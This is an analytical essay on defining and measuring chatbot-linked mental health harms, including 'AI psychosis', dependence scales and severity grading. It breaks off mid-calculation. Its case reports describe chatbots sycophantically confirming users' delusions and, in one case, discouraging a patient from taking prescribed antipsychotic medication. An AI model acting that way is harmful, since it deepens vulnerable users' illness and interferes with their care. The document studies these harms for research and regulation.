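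The relatives in this example can apparently tell that someone spends too much time on a screen, but not that the chatbot is the problem. Researchers who had only the users' answers couldn't tell how much of the 0.70 came from using questionnaires for both traits.

Later researchers fitted statistical models to such matrices to estimate the effects of traits and methods separately. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* notes that these models often fail to reach a solution and that researchers don't agree on how to specify them. It proposes returning to Campbell and Fiske's comparisons, but first using a measurement model to remove random error from the correlations.

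### Correcting for measurement error and testing prediction

Random error makes two scales look more different than they are. A simple correction divides the observed correlation by the highest one that the scales' reliabilities would allow:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of scale 1 × reliability of scale 2)

Suppose a new AI-dependence scale has a reliability of 0.85 and an established internet-addiction scale has a reliability of 0.80. Even if both measured the same trait, their expected correlation would be only √(0.85 × 0.80), or 0.8246. Dividing the observed correlation by this figure corrects for measurement error. If the observed correlation is 0.80, the corrected correlation is 0.80 / 0.8246 = 0.97, so the scales measure nearly the same trait. If the observed correlation is 0.40, the corrected correlation is 0.49, so the two traits share about a quarter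 of their variation.

With 200 participants, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the corrected correlation of 0.97 would run from about 0.90 to slightly above 1, although a real correlation cannot exceed 1. The correction also doesn't remove any part of the correlation that arises because both scales are questionnaires.

A low correlation with existing measures isn't enough either, since a scale of something unrelated to harm, such as musical taste, would also have one. The new measure also needs incremental validity, meaning that it explains variation in an outcome that the old one does not. Suppose researchers count the days of work or school that people miss over six months, and each scale correlates 0.30 with that count. Each then explains 9 per cent of the variation in missed days. Together they explain 12.9 per cent if they correlate 0.40 with each other, but only 10 per cent if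 they correlate 0.80.

Adding a second measure of internet addiction would improve the prediction by about as much as that extra percentage point, because using two imperfect measures of the same trait averages out some of the error in each. The extra point is therefore not evidence that the new scale measures a distinct harm. A developer who reports a small but statistically significant improvement should show that it is larger than the improvement from a second internet addiction measure.

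### What people mean by AI psychosis

Nobody can run these tests properly on AI psychosis yet, because researchers don't agree on what it is. In *Over-Defined, Under-Operationalized*, Chereches (2026) searched three databases for definitions from fields including psychiatry, AI safety and media studies, and analysed 14 key texts in full. He found six competing framings. Some researchers treat AI psychosis as a new diagnostic entity, existing psychosis in a new context, or a continuation of older delusions about technology. Others treat it as an engineering failure, a product of the interaction between a person and a chatbot, or a spectrum of cases in which the chatbot's causal role varies.

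Chereches also found nine synonyms for "AI psychosis", each with its own assumptions about cause, but no operational definition precise enough to decide who has it. Legislators, litigants, companies and clinicians already use the concept. Suppose two hospitals each treat 100 patients with psychosis who use chatbots. One counts everybody whose delusions mention AI and reports 40 cases, while the other counts only people with no earlier symptoms and reports 3. If each hospital then compared its "AI psychosis" patients with its other patients, the two could reach opposite conclusions even if neither made a mistake.

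The evidence is also thin. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* included seven articles on AI psychosis. Six were conceptual, and the other tested how chatbots responded to simulated users.

### Whether AI psychosis is a new disorder

Supporters of a separate disorder can point to a mechanism that earlier technology lacked. A television can't reply to a man who thinks it is sending him messages, but a chatbot can agree with him and add details, which he takes up in his next message. Dohnány et al. call this bidirectional belief amplification and ran simulations as a proof of concept. According to *Characterizing the spiral*, the simulated user's paranoia and the chatbot's sycophancy, its tendency to agree, reinforced each other. The result resembled folie à deux, a rare condition in which one person takes on another's delusions.

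If this loop keeps the delusions going, patients should improve unusually quickly once they stop using the chatbot. The published accounts are also fairly consistent, describing delusions and lost sleep without hallucinations, sometimes in people with no history of psychosis. A Psychiatric News special report discusses a preliminary proposal to recognise AI-induced psychosis as a new clinical syndrome.

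The opposing view is that existing psychiatric diagnoses already cover these cases. *AI psychosis is not a new threat* describes AI psychosis as familiar psychopathology in a contemporary form. On this account, chatbots make the problem more serious because they reinforce delusions so easily, but people had delusions about radio and television long before chatbots. Delusions without prominent hallucinations can already count as delusional disorder, and an episode that clears up within a month can count as brief psychotic disorder.

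The DSM already defines some psychoses by their cause. If a patient becomes psychotic after taking certain drugs, doctors can diagnose substance-induced psychosis, even though the symptoms may resemble schizophrenia. Doctors know from many patients that those drugs can produce psychosis, and they can often confirm exposure with a urine test. A supporter could argue that chatbot-induced psychosis could be defined the same way, but the simulations show only that a harmful loop is possible.

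On present evidence, existing diagnoses adequately describe these patients. Follow-up studies like those Robins and Guze proposed could change that conclusion. Researchers could compare people whose delusions arose during heavy chatbot use with other patients having a first episode of psychosis, matched for age, drug use and family history. A separate diagnosis would be useful to doctors if the chatbot users recovered once they stopped using chatbots and stayed well without medication, but not if they went on to develop schizophrenia as often as the other patients.

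### Four roles a chatbot can play

A less ambitious approach is to ask what the chatbot contributed, rather than whether the patient has AI psychosis. Matthew Flathers, Spencer Roux and the psychiatrist John Torous proposed four roles a chatbot might play in The Lancet Digital Health in 2026. Torous explains them in Harvard University's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?*. The last column of the table shows what each role implies about causation.

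| Role | What the chatbot does | Likely course without it |
|---|---|---|
| Catalyst | Triggers psychotic symptoms in someone with no previous psychotic illness | The person stays well |
| Amplifier | Makes existing symptoms worse | The person is ill, but less severely |
| Co-author | Develops a story with the user that encourages risky action | The person may have the belief without acting on it |
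| Object | Becomes the subject of the delusion | The person is about as ill, with a different delusion |

In Torous's example of the object role, a man with emerging schizophrenia believes a chatbot has supernatural powers. Taking the chatbot away would probably not stop the schizophrenia. In his example of an amplifier, a patient who has been managing an illness well begins a romance with a chatbot, stays up all night talking to it and withdraws from other people. For the co-author role, he cites a British teenager who broke into Windsor Castle in 2021 intending to kill the Queen, after a chatbot had reinforced his claim to be an assassin. Torous considers the catalyst role the truest form of AI psychosis, but also very rare and hard to prove.

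The roles improve on a single label because they call for different responses. Making a chatbot less agreeable might help where it is an amplifier, but would do little where it is only an object. The roles also overlap, so coders should answer yes or no for each. For example, the warehouse worker's chatbot confirmed his theory, built on it and claimed to be conscious, so coders could defend at least three of the roles.

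The line between catalyst and amplifier is especially unclear. Torous describes an amplifier as worsening symptoms in a patient with a documented history of psychosis or delusions. A woman who had been growing suspicious for a month before she installed a chatbot, but had never seen a doctor about it, would have no such history. She would not clearly fit the catalyst role either, because her symptoms came first.

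### What the Vanderbilt records show

In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (2026), Bergson, Vassall and colleagues at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee later applied the four roles to real patients. They searched for words related to AI in the notes of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care between December 2022 and April 2026, and kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder. After they discarded incidental matches, 73 patients remained.

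Two raters read the notes and sorted these patients into three groups. They rated 28 as having AI psychosis, meaning that chatbot use had worsened their psychosis. Another 28 had no documented chatbot use but had delusions that involved AI, and 17 had used a chatbot for neutral purposes such as finding recipes.

| | AI psychosis | AI in delusions only | Neutral use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 28 | 28 | 17 |
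| Median age | 27.5 | 36.5 | 29 |
| In a first psychotic episode | 17 (60.7%) | 8 (28.6%) | 3 (17.6%) |
| Previous psychiatric hospitalisation | 16 | 22 | 14 |
| Diagnosis of unspecified psychosis | 8 | 14 | 0 |

Within the AI psychosis group, raters judged the chatbot to be an amplifier in 18 cases, an object in 6, a catalyst in 3 and a co-author in none. One patient fitted none of the roles. The raters agreed on 86.1 per cent of the group assignments and 83.3 per cent of the roles. Bergson and colleagues don't report kappa, but it would be roughly 0.79 for the groups and 0.68 for the roles if the raters used each label about as often as it appears in the final results.

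The most interesting finding is the high share of first episodes, although with 28 patients the 95 per cent interval runs from about 42 to 76 per cent. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people in the early phase of a psychotic illness may be particularly vulnerable to chatbots. Age could explain part of the difference from the group whose delusions merely involved AI, since psychosis often begins in early adulthood. It explains less of the difference from neutral users, who were about as young as the AI psychosis group.

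A first psychotic episode also doesn't mean that the patient was previously healthy. Of the 28 patients, 17 were in a first episode and 16 had been in a psychiatric hospital before, so at least five belonged to both groups. At least seven of the 18 patients in the amplifier group were in a first episode, because only 11 of the 28 patients were not. The raters evidently thought that these patients had symptoms before the chatbot made them worse, although none had the documented history of psychosis that Torous's definition requires.

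The study can't show whether AI psychosis differs from existing disorders, because everyone in it already had a diagnosis of one. It couldn't include people with chatbot-related delusions whom no doctor had diagnosed with psychosis. The diagnoses don't suggest a distinct group either. Doctors might give patients with a new disorder the residual diagnosis of unspecified psychosis, but that diagnosis was less common among patients with documented chatbot use than among those whose delusions involved AI without it.

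The records are also a poor guide to causation. To apply the label, raters had to judge from clinicians' notes that the chatbot had worsened the psychosis. Psychiatrists are probably more likely to ask about ChatGPT when a young patient has just fallen ill than when a patient has had schizophrenia for 20 years, which would inflate the share of first episodes. The absence of co-authors may only mean that notes rarely describe how a conversation developed.

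Bergson and colleagues calculate a prevalence of 0.013 per cent and report that this converges with OpenAI's estimates. OpenAI estimated that 0.07 per cent of weekly users and 0.01 per cent of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. But these figures measure different things. Their Vanderbilt figure is the share of mental health patients with a documented chatbot-related worsening over more than three years, while OpenAI counted possible symptoms regardless of cause.

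Of the 28 cases, 24 appeared in the notes after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model known for flattering its users. But by then more people were using chatbots and more doctors had heard of the problem, and Bergson and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't establish causation. The preprint's title, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, continued with the phrase "evidence of the new clinical phenomenon", a claim that the published title leaves out.

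Chat logs would provide a second method, as Campbell and Fiske recommended. *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, from the University of California, San Francisco, describes interest there in studying them. If one team rated the chatbot's role from the logs and another rated it from medical notes alone, researchers could see whether "amplifier" means the same thing in both.

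### Sleep loss, drugs and earlier illness

Individual cases show how hard it is to isolate the chatbot's effect. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old medical professional, Ms A, who had depression, anxiety and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder but no history of psychosis. After 36 hours without sleep while on call, she began asking GPT-4o whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself. ChatGPT warned that it could not replace him, but also told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging and that she wasn't crazy. Within hours of another sleepless night, she was in a psychiatric hospital, convinced that she could communicate with him.

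She recovered on an antipsychotic and went home after seven days. Three months later she fell ill again with the same belief.

| | First episode | Second episode |
|---|---|---|
| Lost sleep | Yes, while on call and chatting | Yes, during air travel |
| Prescription stimulant | Yes | Yes |
| Antipsychotic medication | Not yet prescribed | Her psychiatrist had stopped it |
| Intensive chatbot use | Yes | Yes |
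| Chatbot encouraged the delusion | Yes | Largely not |

Sleep loss, a stimulant and intensive chatbot use were present in both of her psychotic episodes, so the case can't show which of them mattered. The clearest difference in the chatbot's behaviour was that it gave her little encouragement the second time. She still relapsed, which suggests that encouragement wasn't necessary for the relapse. It may still have contributed to the first episode, since a person who has already had a delusion may return to it more easily. Pierre and colleagues read the logs and concluded that the chatbot had helped the original delusion to form. They think her episodes fit brief psychotic disorder or a manic psychosis, both existing diagnoses.

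*Machine Madness* (Caldwell and Ho, 2025) reports a case with even more competing explanations. A 41-year-old man called the police from a hotel because he believed unseen forces were targeting him for his work with AI. He had been working longer and longer hours with AI tools and hardly sleeping. He had also used cannabis, testosterone and growth hormone, and had a history of psychosis induced by cannabis and anabolic steroids.

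All of his delusions were about AI, and Caldwell and Ho think his use of it probably made his symptoms worse by depriving him of sleep. That is plausible, but the content of a delusion is weak evidence of its cause. A man who works with AI all day is likely to have delusions about AI, whatever the cause of his psychosis. He refused further treatment and left the next day, so nobody could see whether the delusions faded as the drugs wore off.

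The label "AI psychosis" alone omits the information that a doctor needs most. Records of suspected chatbot-related psychosis should state whether the person had earlier psychotic or manic symptoms, how much they had slept, and which drugs and medicines they had taken, with dates where possible. Without those fields, researchers could not test whether the label predicts anything beyond what the other causes predict.

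### Dependence and internet addiction

Researchers have many more measurements of AI dependence, but they define "dependence" in conflicting ways. Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026), in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use and found that authors often used "dependence", "addiction" and "overreliance" interchangeably. One 2025 paper stated that AI dependency was gaining recognition as a form of behavioural addiction, while another argued that dependence is generally less severe than addiction. Researchers also disagree about whether problematic AI use is distinct from other problematic technology use.

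The Large Language Model Dependency Scale, or LLM-D12, avoids some of this confusion by measuring two kinds of dependency separately. Users rate how much they agree with 12 statements, each on a scale from 1 to 6. Six statements measure instrumental dependency, such as feeling uneasy about making decisions without the model. The other six measure relationship dependency, such as feeling less need to talk to other people.

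*Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency Scale* (Tran, El-Haj and colleagues, 2026) tested the scale on 386 people in Spain. It reports good discriminant validity, but most of the evidence concerns whether the two halves of the scale differ from each other. That evidence doesn't show that either half differs from internet addiction. When Tran and colleagues used internet addiction and four other measures to predict dependency, the standardised coefficients for internet addiction were 0.25 for the instrumental half and 0.27 for the relationship half. They interpret this as convergent validity, meaning that the scale is related to the things it should be related to.

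Their results also allow a rough test of discriminant validity. All five measures together explained 26 per cent of the variation in instrumental dependency and 18 per cent in relationship dependency. Internet addiction alone can't have explained more than that, so its correlations with the two halves of the LLM-D12 were at most 0.51 and 0.43. Correcting for the scales' reliabilities raises those limits to 0.62 and 0.52, still well below the 0.97 in the invented example. The LLM-D12 therefore probably measures more than internet addiction. However, the study recruited only people who used a model almost daily or felt dependent on one, and restricting a sample in this way tends to lower correlations.

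Loneliness and depression are harder to distinguish from relationship dependency, and Tran and colleagues measured neither. Two of the six relationship statements are about feeling less alone. In the studies that Dagnino and colleagues reviewed, emotional dependence on AI was associated with loneliness and anxious attachment, while addiction-like use was associated with depression. There is also little evidence yet that separating the two halves improves prediction, since none of the five outside measures was significantly more strongly related to one half than to the other.

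Coşkun Aslan, Uncular and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation and Validation of the Turkish Version of the Large Language Model Dependency Scale*, gave the scale to 55 people twice, a week apart, and the two scores correlated 0.70. Its internal consistency, a measure of how well answers to its statements agree on one occasion, was 0.87. The correction for measurement error depends on which of these figures is used. If the AI-dependence scale in the invented example had a reliability of 0.70 instead of 0.85, an observed correlation of 0.80 would be corrected to an impossible 1.07. Developers should state which kind of reliability they used. Coşkun Aslan and colleagues also say that the LLM-D12 measures dependency, not a clinical addiction.

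Other scales are modeled on addiction. The Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale adapts the DSM-5 criteria for addiction, and a six-item scale of problematic chatbot use adapts a questionnaire on social media addiction. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* counts at least seven instruments for measuring such use, each supported by only a few studies. Borrowing questions weakens a test of discriminant validity, because if two questionnaires differ only in whether they mention social media or a chatbot, part of their correlation comes from the shared wording.

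Borrowed criteria can also count ordinary benefits as symptoms. Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Frictionless Love*, looked for six components of behavioural addiction in Reddit posts about AI companions. One component, mood modification (using the chatbot to regulate one's emotions), was often associated with AI romantic partners. But people also call friends to feel better, and that isn't usually considered a sign of addiction. Disruption of a person's life is better evidence of harm, and it appeared more often in posts about AI coaches than in posts about AI romantic partners. Agarwal and colleagues inferred all of these signs from the text of the posts and did not diagnose anyone.

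A cut-off can also create the appearance of a disorder. *Development and Validation of Artificial Intelligence Addiction Scale for Researchers* sets its "high" band at the 75th percentile, so about a quarter of the original sample would score high even if everyone in it were well. The paper warns that a high score doesn't indicate clinical addiction, but a headline about a quarter of researchers being at high risk could easily leave that out.

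### The precedent of gaming disorder

Psychiatrists have already debated whether problematic video gaming differs from existing disorders. In 2013 the DSM-5 listed internet gaming disorder as a condition for further study, with nine proposed criteria that resembled those for gambling and substance use. The World Health Organization went further and included gaming disorder in ICD-11, which member states adopted in 2019 and which took effect in 2022. The diagnosis requires impaired control over gaming, increasing priority for gaming over other activities, and continued gaming despite negative consequences. The pattern must seriously impair the person's life and normally last at least 12 months.

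In 2017 researchers led by Espen Aarseth urged the WHO to drop its proposed diagnosis of gaming disorder. They argued that the research was of low quality, that the criteria relied too heavily on those for substance use and gambling, and that experts didn't agree on the symptoms. They also feared that a diagnosis would stigmatise the many people who play a lot without harm. Other critics argued that heavy gaming is often a way of coping with depression or anxiety, in which case a gaming diagnosis could distract doctors from the underlying problem.

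Supporters, including Hans-Jürgen Rumpf and John Saunders, replied that people were already seeking treatment because they could not control their gaming, and that a diagnosis would make that treatment easier to provide and study. They also pointed out that the requirement for serious impairment excludes enthusiasts who play for many hours but are otherwise fine.

Supporters of the gaming disorder diagnosis had a good answer to the worry about healthy players, which was to require impairment. That requirement does much less to distinguish gaming disorder from depression, because depression also impairs people. To show that the two disorders differ, researchers would need to show that the gaming diagnosis predicts the course of the illness or the response to treatment better than a diagnosis of depression alone.

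The developers of an AI-dependence category can learn from both sides of the debate over gaming disorder. They should require loss of control and impairment, which would exclude a programmer who uses a chatbot for work eight hours a day. They should also measure depression, loneliness and social anxiety in the same people and publish the corrected correlations. Most of the studies that Dagnino and colleagues reviewed surveyed people only once, and more than half used only students. This is weaker evidence than the many patients who sought treatment for gaming, and even that did not convince everyone that gaming disorder was a separate condition.

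### Harms that are not new disorders

ICD-11 also lists hazardous gaming, a pattern of gaming that raises the risk of harm to health, among factors that influence health, outside the chapter on mental disorders. A regulator can similarly treat a pattern of chatbot use as a health risk without classifying it as a disorder. A worsened illness can also count as AI-induced user harm, just as asthma attacks caused by air pollution could be counted without identifying a new kind of asthma.

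*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties with no psychiatric history who took psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at an event, then slept about five hours over six nights while talking to GPT-4o. The chatbot told him he might be "at the frontier of human consciousness" and that he was not broken but expanding. Doctors diagnosed a substance-induced manic episode with psychotic features. Shah and Morrin think the drugs were the more likely cause and call any contribution from the chatbot speculative.

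The chatbot also discouraged him from taking olanzapine, the antipsychotic the emergency department had prescribed. He refused it and said the chatbot's advice had influenced his decision, but he accepted it after doctors detained him in hospital. The evidence that the chatbot contributed to his refusal is much stronger than the evidence that it contributed to his mania. A category for interference with treatment would cover this harm, which the company could prevent. The harm would probably go unrecorded if the taxonomy covered only AI psychosis.

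It can be hard to tell whether a chatbot is contributing to a patient's symptoms, even when the illness is already known. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026), in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, describe a 19-year-old who improved little after six weeks on an antipsychotic and was spending most evenings alone with an AI chatbot. The chatbot may have been sustaining his delusions, or he may have turned to it because the medication wasn't working.

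For a regulator, a harm category has incremental validity if recording the chatbot's part helps to prevent injuries. Suppose 10,000 people with a known psychotic illness use a chatbot, and 3,000 of them relapse in a year. The company then stops the chatbot from confirming delusions, and 2,700 of a similar 10,000 users relapse the next year. If a controlled comparison shows that the change caused the difference, it prevented 300 relapses. All of these patients have a diagnosis that existed before chatbots, so an agency that counted only new disorders would have reported zero cases in both years.

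The category's name should describe an outcome and an exposure, as "Worsening of psychosis during chatbot use" does, and leave the cause to the attribution field. Such a name makes it harder for a company to dismiss a report on the grounds that AI psychosis is not a recognised diagnosis. It also reminds the doctor who files the report to treat any mania or drug use as well.

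## Building and testing a severity scale

"Worsening of psychosis during chatbot use" could describe a man who sleeps badly for a week or one who spends three months in hospital. A regulator needs a severity scale to tell these cases apart, and the scale's developers first have to decide what makes one harm worse than another.

### What to grade by

How a severity scale ranks users depends on what it measures, as three invented cases show. A warehouse worker spends two weeks in hospital with delusions and then recovers. A student stops seeing her friends for ten months because she prefers her chatbot, and feels a little sad about it. A third user gives up his job to look after a machine he believes he has awakened, and he has never felt better.

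| | Death or hospital admission | Daily functioning | Distress | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse worker | Severe | Severe | Moderate | Mild |
| Student | None | Moderate | Mild | Severe |
| Man who gave up his job | None | Severe | None | Not yet known |

Deaths and hospital admissions are the easiest harms to verify, because they leave official records. A scale that left out less severe harms would miss much of what people report. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyses 185 reports of mental health harm linked to chatbots. Four mentioned a death by suicide and 11 mentioned suicidal thoughts, but about 75 described a loss of insight, which in psychiatry means a person no longer recognises that they are ill. Admission is also an imperfect measure of severity, because it depends partly on things unrelated to the illness, such as whether a hospital has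 a free bed.

Grading harm by loss of daily functioning would capture what happened to the student and to the man who gave up his job. But coders need to know how the person lived before, and they will underrate people who keep going while very ill, such as a nurse who works every shift while planning her suicide.

Users can report distress, but some harmful conversations are pleasant. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average.

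How long a harm lasts and whether it can be reversed matter a great deal to the injured person, but nobody knows either when a report arrives. An agency can record the worst grade reached so far and check again after six months.

Some scales raise the grade when an incident affects more people. This makes sense for a power cut, but one user's death is no less severe because nobody else died. An agency can grade the harm to each person separately and publish the number of people at each grade.

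Daily functioning is probably the best main criterion for grading the severity of user harm, with life-threatening events and death as the top grades. Distress and duration can have their own fields in the case record.

### Keeping likelihood and attribution out of the grade

An early severity scale from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) mixed harm with near misses. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0*, harm was "severe" if a small number of people "were or were almost gravely injured or killed". A self-driving car that killed a pedestrian could therefore get the same grade as one that narrowly missed someone, so the severity totals alone did not show how many incidents had hurt people. The annotators recorded near misses in a separate field, where they marked 41 of 100 incidents as actual harm, 15 as near misses and 44 as unclear.

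Raters can also confuse severity with likelihood, even when the form asks about them separately. Jafari and colleagues asked their three psychiatrists to rate how bad the harm from a chatbot's reply would be and how likely it was. The two ratings correlated at 0.91, so the psychiatrists hardly distinguished between them. The psychiatrists also disagreed about severity, with an alpha of almost exactly zero.

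Researchers collecting forecasts can have raters consider each level of harm in turn. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who divided 100 points among five severity levels for each risk, according to MIT FutureTech. This lets an expert who expects a small chance of catastrophe answer differently from one who expects certain but modest damage. A case record doesn't need a likelihood, because the harm has already happened.

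Doubts about causation should not lower the grade either. Suppose a woman dies by suicide after months of talking to a chatbot, and assessors cannot tell whether the chatbot contributed. If they compromise on a middle grade, the agency's figures will hide both the death and the uncertainty about its cause. They should give the death its full grade and record the attribution as "possible". This is particularly important for cases from public databases. Atherton and McGregor (2026) explain in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* that the database records documented allegations and does not independently adjudicate every claim.

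*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes adjusting severity for the vulnerability of the people affected, since a reply that confirms a delusion is more dangerous to someone with psychosis. This is sensible for grading a risk behaviour. But if an injury has already occurred, its grade reflects the user's vulnerability, and adjusting it would count that vulnerability twice.

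### Lessons from two medical scales

Cancer researchers grade the side effects of treatment with the Common Terminology Criteria for Adverse Events (CTCAE), which the US National Cancer Institute publishes. The table summarises the CTCAE's general criteria and adds an invented example of chatbot harm for each grade.

| Grade | General criterion | Chatbot example |
|---|---|---|
| 1, mild | Few or no symptoms, and no need for treatment | A user sleeps badly for a week |
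| 2, moderate | Difficulty with tasks such as shopping or managing money, or a need for minor treatment | He stops paying his bills |
| 3, severe | Difficulty with self-care, or a need for hospital care, without immediate danger to life | He stops washing and hardly eats |
| 4, life-threatening | A need for urgent treatment | He attempts suicide |
| 5, death | Death from the adverse event | He dies by suicide |

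Most side effects also have their own criteria. For example, suicidal thoughts are grade 2 if the patient has no specific plan, and grade 4 if the patient has a plan and seriously intends to die. The criteria refer to whether a patient needs hospital care, not whether they receive it, so a shortage of beds doesn't lower the grade. Investigators judge separately whether the treatment caused the event.

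Drug regulators also distinguish "severe" from "serious". A severe headache is intense, but it is not a serious adverse event unless it leads to something like a hospital admission or lasting disability. California's chatbot law uses both words for psychological harm.

A chatbot scale would need to change some of the CTCAE's criteria. The student who lost her friends can still shop and wash, so she might be rated grade 1 unless the developers add school, work and relationships to the criteria. Clinicians can miss symptoms they cannot see, which is one reason the National Cancer Institute developed a version for patients to fill in themselves. Cancer trials often emphasise side effects at grade 3 or above, which can hide a moderate problem that lasts for months. An agency that published only severe chatbot harms could likewise overlook the student's ten months of isolation.

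Psychiatry had less success with a single overall score. The Global Assessment of Functioning (GAF) entered the DSM in 1987. In its later form, clinicians rated patients on a scale up to 100, based on whichever was worse, their symptoms or their functioning. A patient with suicidal thoughts who worked full-time and a patient with no friends who could not keep a job could both score 45, although they needed very different help.

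DSM-5's developers dropped the GAF in 2013. They objected that its score combined symptoms, suicide risk and disability, and they doubted its reliability in routine practice. They suggested a World Health Organization questionnaire, WHODAS 2.0, which asks about difficulties in six areas of life, including self-care and getting along with people. It takes longer than choosing one number, but it shows where the difficulties are.

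A scale can keep the GAF's rule without losing this information. In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026) had two trainee clinical psychologists grade messages from users of mental health chatbots. Any sign of a crisis, such as a mention of lethal means, puts a message in the top grade. Otherwise, the grade is the higher of the message's distress and impairment ratings. The researchers keep all three components along with the grade, so anyone can check why a message received it.

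### The MIT and CSET scale

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* is the best-known attempt to grade AI harms on a common scale. A large language model reads public reports of each incident and grades it from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) in every category of harm.

The categories come from CSET. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) separated tangible harms, such as injuries and financial losses, from intangible ones, such as violations of privacy. It left severity for later work. CSET's annotators disagreed more often about whether an intangible harm had occurred. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) described a severity scale whose ten categories ranged from physical harm to damage to democratic norms but did not include psychological harm.

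Mylius's preliminary spot checks suggested that about 20 per cent of incidents had a severity grade one or two points away from a human's, and a few differed by much more. Errors were more common in categories that depend on the wording of the reports than in those with numbers to count, so grades for psychological harm may be less reliable. He gives no sample size for these checks.

The tracker now has 13 categories, and psychological harm is one of the three additions. The MIT AI Risk Initiative cautions that the scale rates individual incidents and doesn't capture harms that build up across many events.

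Thompson, in *A Global Perspective on AI Incident Management*, presents a simplified version of the criteria, which MIT adapted for its survey of experts.

| Grade | Physical harm | Financial harm | Intangible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, negligible | No injuries or minor ones | Under $10,000 | Minimal |
| 2, minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Limited or reversible |
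| 3, substantial | 1 to 99 deaths | $1 million to $100 million | Widespread or lasting |
| 4, severe | Large-scale loss of life, under 1 million deaths | $100 million to $100 billion | Systemic or irreversible |
| 5, catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | Over $100 billion | Civilisational |

These grades are reasonable for comparing chatbots with weapons and cyberattacks, but they are far too coarse for injuries to individual users. A teenager's suicide would be "substantial", and several weeks in a psychiatric hospital would probably be "minor". On CSET's early scale, the same suicide would be "severe". The World Health Organization's classes of patient harm, which *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) uses to grade bad medical advice, put death in a separate class above "severe". A law that says "severe" without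 naming a scale would therefore leave unclear which harms it covers.

Gomez and colleagues tested the MIT severity levels on ten incidents, as part of a procedure for deciding which incidents need an international response. One was the psychological harm linked to chatbots, including reported hospital admissions and deaths. It reached level 3 in several categories but level 4 in none, and the procedure had no way to combine categories. Distress and emotional dependence did not match any of the scale's descriptions. The new psychological category may help with that, but it doesn't settle how to grade several moderate harms to the same person.

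### Comparing unlike harms

Mylius doesn't claim that a grade in one category is equivalent to the same grade in another. In the survey version, a company's loss of $2 million and a family's loss of a child are both grade 3. This causes little trouble when readers look at one category at a time, but a law that imposed the same duty on every grade 3 harm would treat the two losses as equal.

Legislators sometimes make such comparisons deliberately. Gomez and colleagues report that an incident can meet the threshold in California's SB 53, which covers the most capable AI models, by killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or by causing more than $1 billion in property damage. That works out to roughly $20 million per person. Because both criteria are in the statute, people can see the comparison and dispute it.

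Averaging severity grades is also a problem because the grades are ordinal, meaning they rank harms without measuring the distance between them. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) treats the MIT grades as ordinal. Suppose one chatbot has four users with grade 1 harms and one who died, at grade 5, while another has five users with grade 2 harms. The first chatbot's average is 1.8 and the second's is 2, so the chatbot linked to a death looks safer.

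The Global Burden of Disease study, which estimates how much health people lose to different illnesses and injuries, offers a more careful way to compare unlike harms. It gives each condition a disability weight between 0 (full health) and 1 (equivalent to death). To set the weights, researchers described two people with different conditions and asked members of the public in several countries which person was healthier. They used a statistical model to turn tens of thousands of people's answers into a scale.

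In the study's 2013 edition, the weight was 0.778 for acute schizophrenia, 0.145 for mild depression and 0.030 for mild anxiety. Multiplying the weight by the duration in years gives the healthy time lost. The loss is 0.778 / 12, or about 0.065 years, for a month of acute schizophrenia and 0.145 years for a year of mild depression. By this measure, the year of depression is more than twice as bad, which few people would guess from the words "acute" and "mild".

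Critics of disability weights point out that most respondents had never had the conditions they compared, and that people who live with a disability often rate it as less bad than others expect. They also point out that each condition has the same weight everywhere, although losing the ability to work does more damage where there is no sick pay. Disability advocates object that the method treats a year of a disabled person's life as worth less than a year of somebody else's. The study's researchers reply that the weights measure loss of health, not the value of a life.

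Adding up small losses can also produce uncomfortable results. A death at 17 takes away about 70 years of life, which counts the same as a year of mild anxiety in about 2,300 people. A health ministry may have to make such comparisons to divide its budget. It would be much harder to defend telling a bereaved family that a chatbot had prevented enough anxiety in other people to outweigh its part in the death.

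Chatbot harms such as emotional overreliance and losing trust in one's own judgement have no disability weight. Using the weight for mild depression would assume that overreliance is equally bad, which researchers have not shown. For now, a regulator can use the existing weights to check whether its severity grades ignore duration, but it should write a separate threshold for each category of harm.

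### Testing agreement with weighted kappa

Unweighted kappa counts every disagreement equally, whether two coders are one grade apart or two. Weighted kappa penalises larger disagreements more. In this invented trial, two coders grade 100 cases.

| | Second coder: mild | Second coder: moderate | Second coder: severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coder: mild | 40 | 8 | 2 |
| First coder: moderate | 8 | 20 | 5 |
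| First coder: severe | 2 | 5 | 10 |

With quadratic weights, the penalty is the square of the distance between the grades, which is 1 for neighbouring grades and 4 for mild against severe. The coders are one grade apart in 26 cases and two grades apart in 4, so the total penalty is 26 + (4 × 4) = 42. If their grades were unrelated, they would be one grade apart in about 44 cases and two apart in 17, for a total of about 112. The formula is then

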